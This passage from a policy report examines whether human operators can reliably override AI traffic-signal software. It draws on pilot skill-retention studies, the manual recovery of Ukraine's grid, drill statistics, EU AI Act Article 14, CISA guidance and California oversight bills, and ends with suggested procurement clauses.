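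| What takes over | Side-road cars served per hour (360 arrive) | Staff needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief plan | 420 | One operator for many junctions | Someone has to prepare it and keep it up to date |
| Outdated plan | 270 | One operator for many junctions | The queue grows as before |
| Flashing yellow and red | About 170 | None once it is running | Few gaps for the side road |
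| Flashing red everywhere, or dark signals as an all-way stop | About 360 | None | Long queues on the main road |
| Police control | As many as the officer allows, up to the road's capacity | At least one officer per junction | Few officers, and no coordination between junctions |

### How many junctions the staff can run

Suppose the city has 200 signals. The Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, since replaced by a second edition, suggests four to seven maintenance technicians and two control-room operators for a system of 101 to 200 signals. These figures count everyone on the payroll, and most of them are off duty at any given hour. For a control room open 24 hours a day, the manual cites a team of one manager, two supervisors and five operators. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, so five operators working about 34 hours each can keep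 one person there.

If two technicians are on call that night, and each needs ten minutes to drive to a cabinet and ten minutes to work on it, they can visit twelve junctions in two hours. Ten police officers could run another ten. The other 178 junctions depend on what their signal controllers do without help. Longer distances between signals can make this worse. The manual contrasts a city centre with 100 signals in one square mile with a rural district with 100 signals spread over 100 square miles.

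A stored plan is therefore the only fallback that can keep traffic moving across the whole city, and police control is best kept for a few critical junctions. But stored plans need upkeep, and the manual cites an estimate of 20 to 25 hours to retime one junction, or 4,000 to 5,000 hours for all 200. Retiming them all over four years would take more than half of one engineer's working time.

A city whose software adjusts its own timings has an obvious reason to cut engineers' work on the stored timing plans, since nobody sees those plans on a normal day. If a learned controller replaces that work altogether, the plans go out of date and the engineers lose practice at writing them.

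### Sixteen airline pilots without their automation

Bainbridge's warning that skills fade without use does not specify which skills fade fastest. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for about five hours each. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours. A copilot carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

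The first part tested flying by hand. Pilots flew with the autopilot on, then with manual controls and a flight director (a display that shows which control movements to make), and then with neither. Only two of the 16 ever practised without either aid, but they mostly flew well. On the way to the airport, they missed 8% of their assigned speeds by more than ten knots with the autopilot, 23% with the flight director and 15% with neither aid. These differences were not statistically significant.

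Partial automation caused the most trouble when pilots broke off a landing and climbed away. They missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds with the flight director and an automatic throttle, but only two of 32 without either. A mode halfway between automatic and manual can therefore be harder than flying by hand, and people need to practise it separately. For signals, this might mean practising both with the software off and with it running under a temporary minimum green.

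The pilots also had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight computer. All 16 had learned this in their original training, but none still practised it.

| Task without the flight computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Identify the point for breaking off the landing | 7 of 16 |
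| Fly the correct heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without a navigation error. Nearly all the pilots could still work the equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Four failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart.

In the last part, the researchers secretly disabled the cockpit's failure alerts and introduced three instrument faults. In 47 of 48 cases, the pilot remarked that something was wrong. The pilots had more trouble working out what it was, and only nine of the 16 diagnosed the faulty heading indicator. When every airspeed reading failed, 15 of the 16 let the aircraft slow down until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times. Pilots who said they practised puzzling readings in their regular training did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that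 such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

Roughly every two minutes, the researchers also asked pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56), which suggests that following what the automation does may help people keep their navigation skills. But the study had only 16 pilots, and the less able navigators may simply have been more easily distracted.

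Nobody had tested these pilots years earlier, so the contrast between their skills is only indirect evidence of forgetting. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer measured forgetting directly in an older experiment, published in 1971. They trained pilots, stopped all their flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' control of the aircraft held up well, but their memory for procedures and awareness of position had deteriorated significantly.

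For a signal operator, starting a relief plan or pressing the manual-advance button is like flying by hand, while judging which approach needs the green, whether the next junction has room for the traffic and what to do afterwards is more like navigating. If signal operators lose skills the way pilots do, an annual reminder of where the buttons are trains the skill they forget least. A better exercise presents a new fault each time, gives operators camera pictures and traffic counts, hides the software's choice and asks what they would do. Casner and colleagues cite evidence that computer-based simulators can maintain such skills, so much of this practice could take place at a desk.

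### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers broke into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. They also disabled equipment that the operators needed to restore power remotely. According to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, field staff went to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual and closed the circuit breakers by hand. All customers had power again within three to six hours.

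SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) reports that 30 substations at one of the companies were off for three hours. (E-ISAC is the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing information about threats.) If, for illustration, a crew needs 45 minutes to reach and restore each substation, restoring all 30 in three hours takes eight crews.

Substations across the companies' networks had also kept manual controls from the Soviet era that crews could operate, E&E News reported. A US homeland security official credited people who "got in trucks and knew where to go". A modern substation with fewer manual controls, or a company that has cut its field staff, might not recover as quickly. SANS warned that utilities with more automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems by hand. Marty Edwards, who then ran the US government's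 response team for industrial control systems, told E&E News that manual control is easier with staff in one small region than with staff spread across several states.

In February 2016, two months after restoring power, the companies were still running their networks in a constrained mode, according to the US government report *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (CISA, 2016), which draws on interviews with company staff. An agency that plans for manual operation should therefore ask how long its staff could sustain it as well as how quickly they could start.

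### What American grid companies had practised

In a US study of the same problem, begun in autumn 2016, staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and NERC asked eight grid companies and operators how they would recover from a blackout without SCADA. All eight said they could carry out their restoration plans, though more slowly and with more people in the field (FERC, 2017).

Some companies keep instructions at the substations, and one has its field staff carry them in their vehicles. Another has arranged for helicopters in case the roads are blocked. In some control rooms, the plan is for staff known as "pinners" to mark the state of each line on a paper map with coloured pins. Several companies list in advance who should go where, but others found that holidays and sickness made such lists hard to keep current, so they preferred to train several people for each task.

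These statements mostly describe what the companies could do, and most of the companies had not included a loss of SCADA in their restoration exercises. The few that had done so learned, for example, that their forms for recording meter readings needed improving and that staff who rarely work in substations needed refresher training. The study team chose companies that it considered competent, many with experience of storms or blackouts, so the average company may be less well prepared.

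The lack of practice is notable because grid operators train more formally than most control room staff. In North America, people who direct the high-voltage grid must hold a NERC certificate, which requires passing an examination and then completing continuing education, part of which uses simulations. An earlier review of nine organisations' restoration plans, FERC (2016), found that most used simulators in their drills. These reproduce the operator's normal screens and calculate how the grid would respond to each command.

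But operators who train on a simulator with every screen working are practicing for the easier version of the emergency. FERC suggests turning off the simulator's remote control and monitoring functions. Operators would then give instructions by phone or radio, and support staff would enter each manual switching step into the simulator to see whether it worked. In *Attacks on Ukraine's Electric Grid*, a report for the US Congress, Humphreys (2024) similarly criticizes exercises that begin with a fully working grid and working communications.

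A certificate shows that an operator knows the work, but not whether the operators on a given shift could do it without their usual screens. A traffic agency could test this cheaply by connecting its training screens to a traffic simulation, hiding half the detector data and having operators direct a colleague who plays the technician at the signal cabinet.

### Six tests

An agency should start testing where mistakes are harmless and move to the street only after the equipment has passed. The table gives a sequence of tests for the imagined junction. The queue there reaches the detector 150 metres back after 14 minutes and the junction behind after 20. If the operator sends the relief plan within two minutes of the alarm and it takes effect within two more, there are at least two minutes to spare.

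| Test | What happens | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Bench test | In a workshop, a tester sends every command to a spare controller at each point in the signal cycle | Every command has its listed effect, and no yellow or red clearance is cut short |
| Commissioning test on site | An operator and a police officer use the real controls at a quiet hour | The lamps, the control-room screen and the controller's log agree |
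| Loss of communications | A technician disconnects the data link, once before a command and once during the relief plan | An alarm sounds, the junction enters the agreed fallback within the agreed time, and the cabinet controls still work |
| Announced drill | Every operator in turn handles a recorded queue | Each chooses the right command within two minutes of the alarm |
| Unannounced drill | The same exercise at 3 a.m. or on a wet Friday evening, with the usual staff and workload | The same limit, with no extra help |
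| Return to automatic | The override ends by timer, by command and after a restart | Clearance times stay complete, the earlier settings return, and the screen shows what is in control |

The tester should also create two conflicting greens on the bench, never in front of drivers, and confirm that the conflict monitor forces the signals to flash. Bench testing lets the tester repeat a command hundreds of times to catch a fault that appears only when the command arrives during a yellow light.

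The communications test has to include reconnection. Suppose an operator sends the relief plan while the link is down, gives up and phones the police. If the system has stored the command, it may start the plan when the link returns an hour later, after the queue has cleared. An undelivered command should expire, and the system should notify the operator when it does. The agency can then repeat the test with the vendor's cloud service disconnected and with mains power off.

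An announced drill shows whether staff can do the task when they expect it, and gives them a chance to ask questions and correct the instructions. An unannounced drill adds the delays of a real evening shift, such as a locked account, a colleague on a break or a crash across town. If operators pass the first and fail the second, the agency should look at staffing and alarms before retraining anyone.

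The return to automatic control is worth testing separately because drivers may see the most confusing behaviour then. When a junction changes timing plans, it can take several cycles to coordinate with neighbouring junctions again. The Federal Highway Administration lists signals in transition between plans as one reason people phone to complain. A transition may also have caused the missing amber lights in Bengaluru. With adaptive software, the tester should check that it doesn't treat traffic counts from the manual period as normal and use them in the next evening's timings.

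### Testing on live traffic

A test on a working junction always affects somebody. If an hour-long test adds 20 seconds to the journeys of 1,500 drivers, the total delay is about eight hours. Most cities would accept that once a year. Crashes are a more serious risk, especially when signals flash, go dark or change in an order that drivers don't expect.

The agency can reduce this risk by testing at a quiet hour, with a technician at the cabinet who can restore normal operation immediately. It should warn the police, the fire service and bus companies, and decide in advance what would end the test early, such as a queue that reaches the detector. It needs the railway's agreement before testing a junction beside a railway crossing.

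Unannounced drills, like planted faults, should use recorded traffic and not affect the real signals. The drill leader also needs an agreed phrase for telling everyone that a real emergency has begun.

Because of these precautions, no drill reproduces a real override at the busiest hour. Causing a real failure at that hour without warning the operator would give better evidence, but a mistake would harm people who had not agreed to take part. The agency can instead review every genuine override as if it were a test, using the times in its log.

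### What thirty successful drills show

Suppose the operators pass 30 unannounced drills in a row. As with the ten planted faults, a perfect record can hide a fairly high failure rate. If no drill out of *n* has failed, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is:

*Highest failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

For 30 drills, this gives 9.5%.

| Drills without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
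|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

If no drill fails, dividing three by the number of drills approximates the highest failure rate compatible with the results. One failure in 30 drills raises that rate to about 15%. Supporting a claim of 1% takes about 470 drills if one fails, instead of 299 if none do.

An agency that runs one drill a week needs almost six years to complete 299 drills. By then it will have replaced some of its operators and probably the software, so the early results may no longer apply. Even 30 drills take two and a half years at one a month.

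The formula also assumes that the drills are comparable with one another and with real events. Thirty passes on quiet afternoons are weak evidence that an override will work on a busy Friday evening. If one of five operators can't do the task but is never scheduled for a drill, the record will stay perfect however many drills are run. The agency should choose the hour and the operator for each drill at random.

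Drills provide more information if they record completion times as well as passes. If the limit is two minutes, operators who always finish in 50 seconds have more room for delay than operators who finish in 1 minute 55. These times help show whether operators can absorb ordinary delays, such as a slow log-in. They are less useful for rare events of a different kind, such as an operator having left the room, because good drill times don't predict how often those happen.

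Equipment is much easier to test repeatedly than people are. At two minutes per run, an automatic bench tester can complete 300 runs in ten hours. An agency can therefore support a claim that its controller obeys the command at least 99% of the time under bench conditions. Its evidence about the people who send the command can still allow for a failure rate near 10%, and more bench testing won't lower that figure.

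Drill results would be more useful to other cities if agencies published them in a common form. Each report would give the number of attempts, every failure, the time of day, the number of staff on duty, whether they had any warning and how long each stage took. Other cities can't compare results when an agency says only that its staff "regularly exercise" the override.

### A factor of ten

Chemical plants and refineries must also decide how far to rely on an operator. They commonly follow IEC 61511, an international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries. To apply it, engineers list the independent protections against each hazard and estimate how much each one reduces the risk.

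When an alarm comes from the plant's ordinary control system, safety analysts usually assume that the operator's response will fail at least one time in ten, so they credit it with reducing the risk by a factor of ten at most. A company that wants to claim a larger reduction has to design and test the alarm as part of a safety system, and even then the operator's reliability limits how much it can claim.

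Even the factor of ten applies only if the alarm does not depend on the equipment whose failure caused the problem, and the operator has written instructions, training and enough time to act. Many companies give no credit if the operator has only a few minutes to respond, so the lane that fills in four minutes would probably not qualify.

This limit is very close to the 9.5% that 30 successful drills can support. The agreement is partly a coincidence, since the industry's figure is a cautious convention and did not come from 30 drills. Still, the limit is a reasonable starting point for a traffic agency. Until the agency has much better evidence, it should plan as if its operators will miss one needed override in ten, or more if its own drills go badly.

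Suppose the side-road queue would reach the junction behind it on 50 evenings a year if nobody intervened. An operator who prevents this nine times out of ten reduces that to five. If the city will accept no more than one, it needs a second protection, such as a detector that starts the relief plan automatically. If the detector also works nine times out of ten, and fails independently of the operator, the queue will reach the junction on average one evening every two years.

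The independence is lost if the queue alarm and the automatic plan both rely on the detector 150 metres back, because one broken detector then disables both and the city cannot multiply the two factors. The alarm could use bus travel times instead. An agency can check for independence during the communications test by disconnecting the detector and seeing whether the operator still gets an alarm.

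## What law and official guidance require

A city can choose to run these tests, but whether anyone can require it to depends on its location and what its software does. In the European Union, a detailed legal duty takes effect in December 2027, though it probably won't cover most software that only adjusts green times. In the United States, the main federal guidance is voluntary, and two California bills on human oversight of infrastructure stalled in 2026.

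### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and placed the heaviest duties on a class of *high-risk* AI systems. Under Article 14, the company that develops such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect when it behaves abnormally
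- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The list in Article 14 covers most of the six stages of an intervention, but the article sets no time limit or success rate and does not mention drills. A vendor could show an inspector a stop button that works but takes a minute too long for the lane that fills in four minutes. The vendor also has to decide what counts as a safe state. Flashing signals prevent conflicting greens, but in the side-road example they would make the queue grow faster.

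The Act lets vendors of infrastructure systems assess their own compliance, so no independent body has to check the design before a system goes on sale. Authorities can investigate later, but a city that wants independent evidence beforehand has to obtain it itself.

### When a signal optimiser is a safety component

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Its infrastructure entry covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Software that controls traffic lights is therefore high-risk only if it is a safety component.

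Under the original definition, a component counted as a safety component if it performed a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. In July 2026 an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus narrowed this definition. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system now performs a safety function if it is meant to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety. Orrick adds that software used only for non-safety aspects of tasks such as optimisation no longer counts as a safety component.

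The European Parliament's summary limits that exclusion to products whose failure poses no health or safety risk. The exclusion may also come too late for traffic signals. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for the new Article 6(1a), eight months after the infrastructure duties begin. The article may not apply to traffic signals at all, because its number places it beside the rule on regulated products such as machinery, whereas Annex III has a separate rule. Until this is clear, a city should ask what the software is for and what happens when it fails.

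The vendor's instructions, sales material and technical documents determine the intended purpose. A vendor that advertises fewer crashes may therefore bring its optimiser into the high-risk class. The table applies the two questions to several kinds of signal software. The answers are interpretations, and a regulator could disagree.

| What the AI does | Safety component? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
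| Adjusts green times to reduce delay, within fixed clearance times | Probably not | Its purpose is efficiency, and its failure mostly causes longer queues |
| Holds every approach on red when a driver seems about to run a red light | Probably | Its purpose is to prevent a crash |
| Gives slow pedestrians more time to cross | Probably | It protects people who would otherwise still be in the road |
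| Clears queues that reach back over a railway crossing | Probably | Its purpose is to keep vehicles off the tracks |
| Reduces delay and can also shorten the yellow light | Arguably | Its purpose is efficiency, but its failure could cause crashes |

A fixed timing plan is outside the Act altogether, because it follows rules that people wrote and infers nothing from data.

The European Commission has published draft guidelines on high-risk classification, whose examples it describes as non-exhaustive and open to revision. The guidelines are not legally binding, although the law firm ADVANT Nctm calls them the main current reference. William Fry, another law firm, reports that the Commission resisted pressure to read the high-risk class broadly, which makes an ordinary optimiser less likely to fall within it. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that under the draft a system can be high-risk even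 when people take part in its decisions. A vendor therefore could not avoid the high-risk duties by having an operator approve what the software does.

The Act may well cover cameras that detect pedestrians but not the signal-timing software that causes queues on side roads.

### A later start and missing standards

The infrastructure duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved the start to 2 December 2027. The transport technology association ERTICO reports that the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the European Parliament's summary, the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support are in place.

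A vendor that follows an official *harmonised standard* is legally presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's original April 2025 deadline for the standards. Without a harmonised standard on oversight, each vendor has to work out for itself what "effectively" means in Article 14.

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, describes two international documents from 2024 that offer some help in the meantime. ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers whether people can observe a system and take control of it, and how to verify that they can. ISO/IEC TR 5469 includes the use of non-AI protections around equipment that AI controls, similar to the way a conflict monitor protects a junction. Following these documents does not create the legal presumption, but a buyer can still ask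 a vendor to use them.

### What the vendor owes and what the city owes

The Act calls the company that develops a system the *provider* and the organisation that uses it the *deployer*. For traffic signals, these are usually the vendor and the city. If the system is high-risk, the Act divides the main duties between them as follows.

| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Builds in controls, or identifies measures for the deployer to take | Assigns people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
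| Instructions | Explains the system's limits and how to oversee it | Follows the instructions and monitors the system |
| Logs | Makes the system record events automatically | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Problems | Corrects faults and reports serious incidents | Suspends use if the system presents a risk, and informs the provider and the authorities |

An override can fail because of a gap between the vendor's duties and the city's. The vendor might specify that someone must watch the queue alarms at all times, while the city pays for only one operator, who also handles crashes. An alarm that sounds during a crash could then go unanswered, even though both the vendor and the city could document their arrangements. The requirement that operators have authority is more useful, because a city would struggle to defend a rule that makes the operator wake a supervisor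 for permission to override the signals.

Six months is also a short time to keep logs. If a city ran a drill every month but reviewed its overrides once a year, the logs from half the drills would be gone by the review.

A city can become a provider itself if it changes what the software is for. For example, a city that buys an ordinary optimiser and then relies on its queue detection to keep cars off a railway crossing has turned the software into a safety component. The city then takes on the provider's duties, including designing the oversight.

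None of the duties in the table applies to an optimiser outside the high-risk class. The Act does have a general provision on staff knowledge of AI, but the Omnibus weakened it. According to the law firm Abreu Advogados, organisations no longer have to ensure sufficient knowledge and need only take measures to promote it, such as training.

### Advice from nine security agencies

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* covers a wider range of systems, but following it is voluntary. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it in December 2025 with eight other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. *Operational technology* means equipment that monitors or controls physical processes, and the agencies mention automated traffic flow as an example.

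The agencies urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". They advise limiting such control unless a human is in the loop. Where AI changes the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds or separate sensors to create points where people intervene.

Traffic operators could not apply this by approving every decision, because even one approval per two-minute cycle at each of the 196 signal systems in the Tees Valley would produce 98 requests a minute. It would be more workable to let the software act within limits and alert an operator when, for example, a queue reaches a detector that the software does not use. Sharma and Pursiainen similarly recommend supervision with an override for steady operation, prior approval for decisions with serious consequences, such as restoring service, and full automation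 for tasks too fast for people.

Under the guidance, infrastructure owners should also make sure any process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control. They should set the thresholds for reverting in advance, such as a minimum level of performance, and their safety and emergency procedures should include instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI. For a traffic agency, these instructions would cover who switches the software off, from where, and which timing plan runs next.

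The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or their own senses. They also write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

All of this fits the evidence from aviation and power grids, but the guidance does not specify how quickly a reversion should work or how often staff should practise it. Both of its worked examples involve predictive maintenance, where people have plenty of time. In one, the AI is meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and in the other it can read data but not control anything. A traffic operator who has only twenty minutes to relieve a side road needs more specific advice.

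### Two California bills

State Senator Jerry McNerney tried to require human oversight in California. His first bill, SB 833, covered state agencies that run critical infrastructure. After it stalled in 2025, he introduced SB 1011 for electricity and gas utilities (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*).

| | SB 833, as amended in July 2025 | SB 1011, as introduced in February 2026 | SB 1011, as amended in May 2026 |
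|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covered | State agencies | Electricity and gas utilities | Electricity and gas utilities |
| Human approval | Before any plan or action, unless this would be substantially disruptive | For every output of a high-risk system | Rules for the state's utilities commission to write by 2028 |
| Override | No explicit requirement | Qualified staff can change any system's output | No explicit requirement |
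| Checks | Real-time monitoring and an annual assessment | Logs of every action and 18 months of testing under human audit | Plans that show compliance with the commission's rules |
| Last action | Held in committee, 13 August 2026 | Amended | Moved to the inactive file, 28 May 2026 |

SB 833 would have covered some traffic signals. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025) notes that Caltrans, California's transport department, has piloted AI-based adaptive control on some corridors. Because approving each signal change would be disruptive, Caltrans could have reviewed the software's actions periodically instead, though the bill did not specify how often. Someone would still have had to monitor the signals in real time, but the bill did not explicitly give that person the right to a control that stopped the software.

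Industry groups led by TechNet objected mainly to SB 833's incident-reporting system, which McNerney removed from the bill in July 2025. A committee estimate on CalMatters' *SB 833* page put the remaining cost at possibly tens of millions of dollars a year across the agencies. The bill had passed the Senate 37–0, but the Assembly's appropriations committee held it six weeks after the bill's duties were supposed to start.

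The Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *SB 1011* (2026) warns that the first version of the bill defined automated decision systems so broadly that it included equipment that contains no AI, such as automatic reclosers, which restore power after a temporary fault, and valves that shut off gas when the pressure changes. Such equipment might be unable to do its job if a person had to approve every output. The bill could therefore have prevented a utility from installing the kind of automatic valve that would have closed sooner at San Bruno.

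McNerney then limited the bill to AI and left the details to the utilities commission. GovBuddy's copy of the bill, *SB 1011* (2026), set four tests for the people who approve an AI system's output. They needed relevant expertise, enough time and information, and authority to reject the output without being penalized. They also had to be free of targets or working practices that made rejection impractical. These tests closely match the four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed. The last test would have applied to a manager who judges operators on main-road speed.

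The May amendments appear to have deleted the tests, which are missing from the summary of the amended bill in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1011* (2026). The bill still required enough staff for meaningful review. The California Chamber of Commerce remained opposed, arguing that the definition of AI still covered decades of standard utility technology. The Southern California Public Power Authority also objected that public utilities would have to write a policy even if they used no AI.

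LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026) page lists no action after McNerney moved the bill to the inactive file. The deadline for passing bills in California's two-year session was 31 August 2026, so another attempt to pass the proposal would need a new bill.

California's SB 53 (2025) regulates the developers of large AI models, and Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) requires a risk management policy where AI controls critical infrastructure. Neither law requires a city to show that its operators can override its traffic signals.

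### How an oversight rule can make things worse

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, thinks many oversight requirements do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and compares what they expect of people with research on what people can do. Green concludes that people mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies call for.

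According to Green, the policies also give flawed algorithms undeserved legitimacy. An agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing to the person who checks it, instead of fixing or abandoning the software. A city could tell residents of the side road that an operator can always lengthen their green light, even if the operator never sees the queue. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan.

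In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the overseer nearest to an accident can take the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. She compares that person to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver. Three Mile Island is one of her cases.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The NTSB found that she had been looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for lacking measures against automation complacency, the known tendency of people to monitor automated systems badly.

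### The best case for oversight laws

If the law doesn't require a way for operators to intervene, they may not have one. The gas controller in the Merrimack Valley accident saw the alarms but could not close any valves. Vendors have little reason to build a stop command that customers don't request, and cities short of money have little reason to staff a control room at night. A law can require both before an accident shows they are needed.

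Much of Green's evidence concerns officials who use an algorithm's score to judge a person, such as in bail decisions. These officials often never learn what the right decision was. A signal operator, by contrast, can check a camera to see whether the road is full, and the M25 operators checked radar alerts in much the same way. People can be useful overseers when they have separate evidence and enough time, so poor results in one kind of work should not rule out oversight in another.

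A well-written law can also protect the operator from the blame that Elish describes. The AI Act makes the deployer responsible for giving operators training and authority. If a city has provided neither, it has breached that duty, and the operator can cite the breach in their defence. Lawmakers can also set time limits, such as the 30 minutes in the US valve rule, provided that they carefully define when the time starts.

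Green could reply that a city might never have bought the flawed software without the reassurance of having an operator. This objection is serious where trained people would otherwise make the decision. It is weaker for traffic signals, where the alternative is often an outdated timing plan that nobody checks either. Green's demand for evidence is still sound, and an oversight law could incorporate it by requiring an agency to publish its drill results before relying on an operator as a safeguard.

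### Contract clauses that produce evidence

A city can already demand much of this evidence in its contract with the vendor. The EU's model clauses for public buyers of AI, updated in March 2025, cover human oversight but leave the practical details to the parties. CISA and its partner agencies recommend contract terms that let the user disable AI features. They also suggest asking whether a product can run without continuous access to the vendor's cloud.

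The next table lists clauses that apply these ideas to the imagined city. The figures are examples, and each city would need to set its own based on its time margins.

| Clause | Example | Evidence it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | The junction accepts a command to leave adaptive control within 10 seconds in 99% of tests, and the stored plan starts by the end of the next cycle | Timed results at acceptance and after each software update |
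| Drills | The vendor supports 12 unannounced drills a year with recorded traffic, at times the city chooses | Every failure and completion time |
| Logs | The city owns the override records and keeps them for five years | Data that the city can analyse and publish without permission |
| Operation without the vendor | Once a year, the city disconnects the vendor's cloud for 24 hours | A list of the commands and displays that stopped working |

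The response-time clause should cover only what the vendor controls, from the operator's click to the change at the junction. The city is responsible for the time between the alarm and the click, and should measure it separately. Otherwise each can blame the other for a delay. The clause should also set a penalty for slow responses, such as a reduced monthly fee until the vendor fixes the fault.

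A city that runs 12 drills a year will complete 60 over a five-year contract. If none fails, the results are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5%. If the vendor retrains a learned controller every year and the city restarts its count each time, each count includes only 12 drills, and 12 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. The contract should therefore require notice of each retraining and a new round of automated bench tests, which take hours instead of months.

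Disconnecting the cloud for a day prepares the city for an outage, but less so for a vendor that goes out of business or provides inconsistent support, as with RHODES in Pinellas County. The vendor should therefore have to hand over current timing plans, passwords and documentation on request, in a form the city's staff can use. The city should request them once while the vendor can still answer questions.

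A vendor may want a clause that makes the city's operators responsible for stopping any harmful output. The city could limit that clause to problems that its drills show operators can catch in time. An operator without a queue alarm needs seven minutes to catch the queue on the lane that fills in four, so the vendor could not hold that operator responsible for it.
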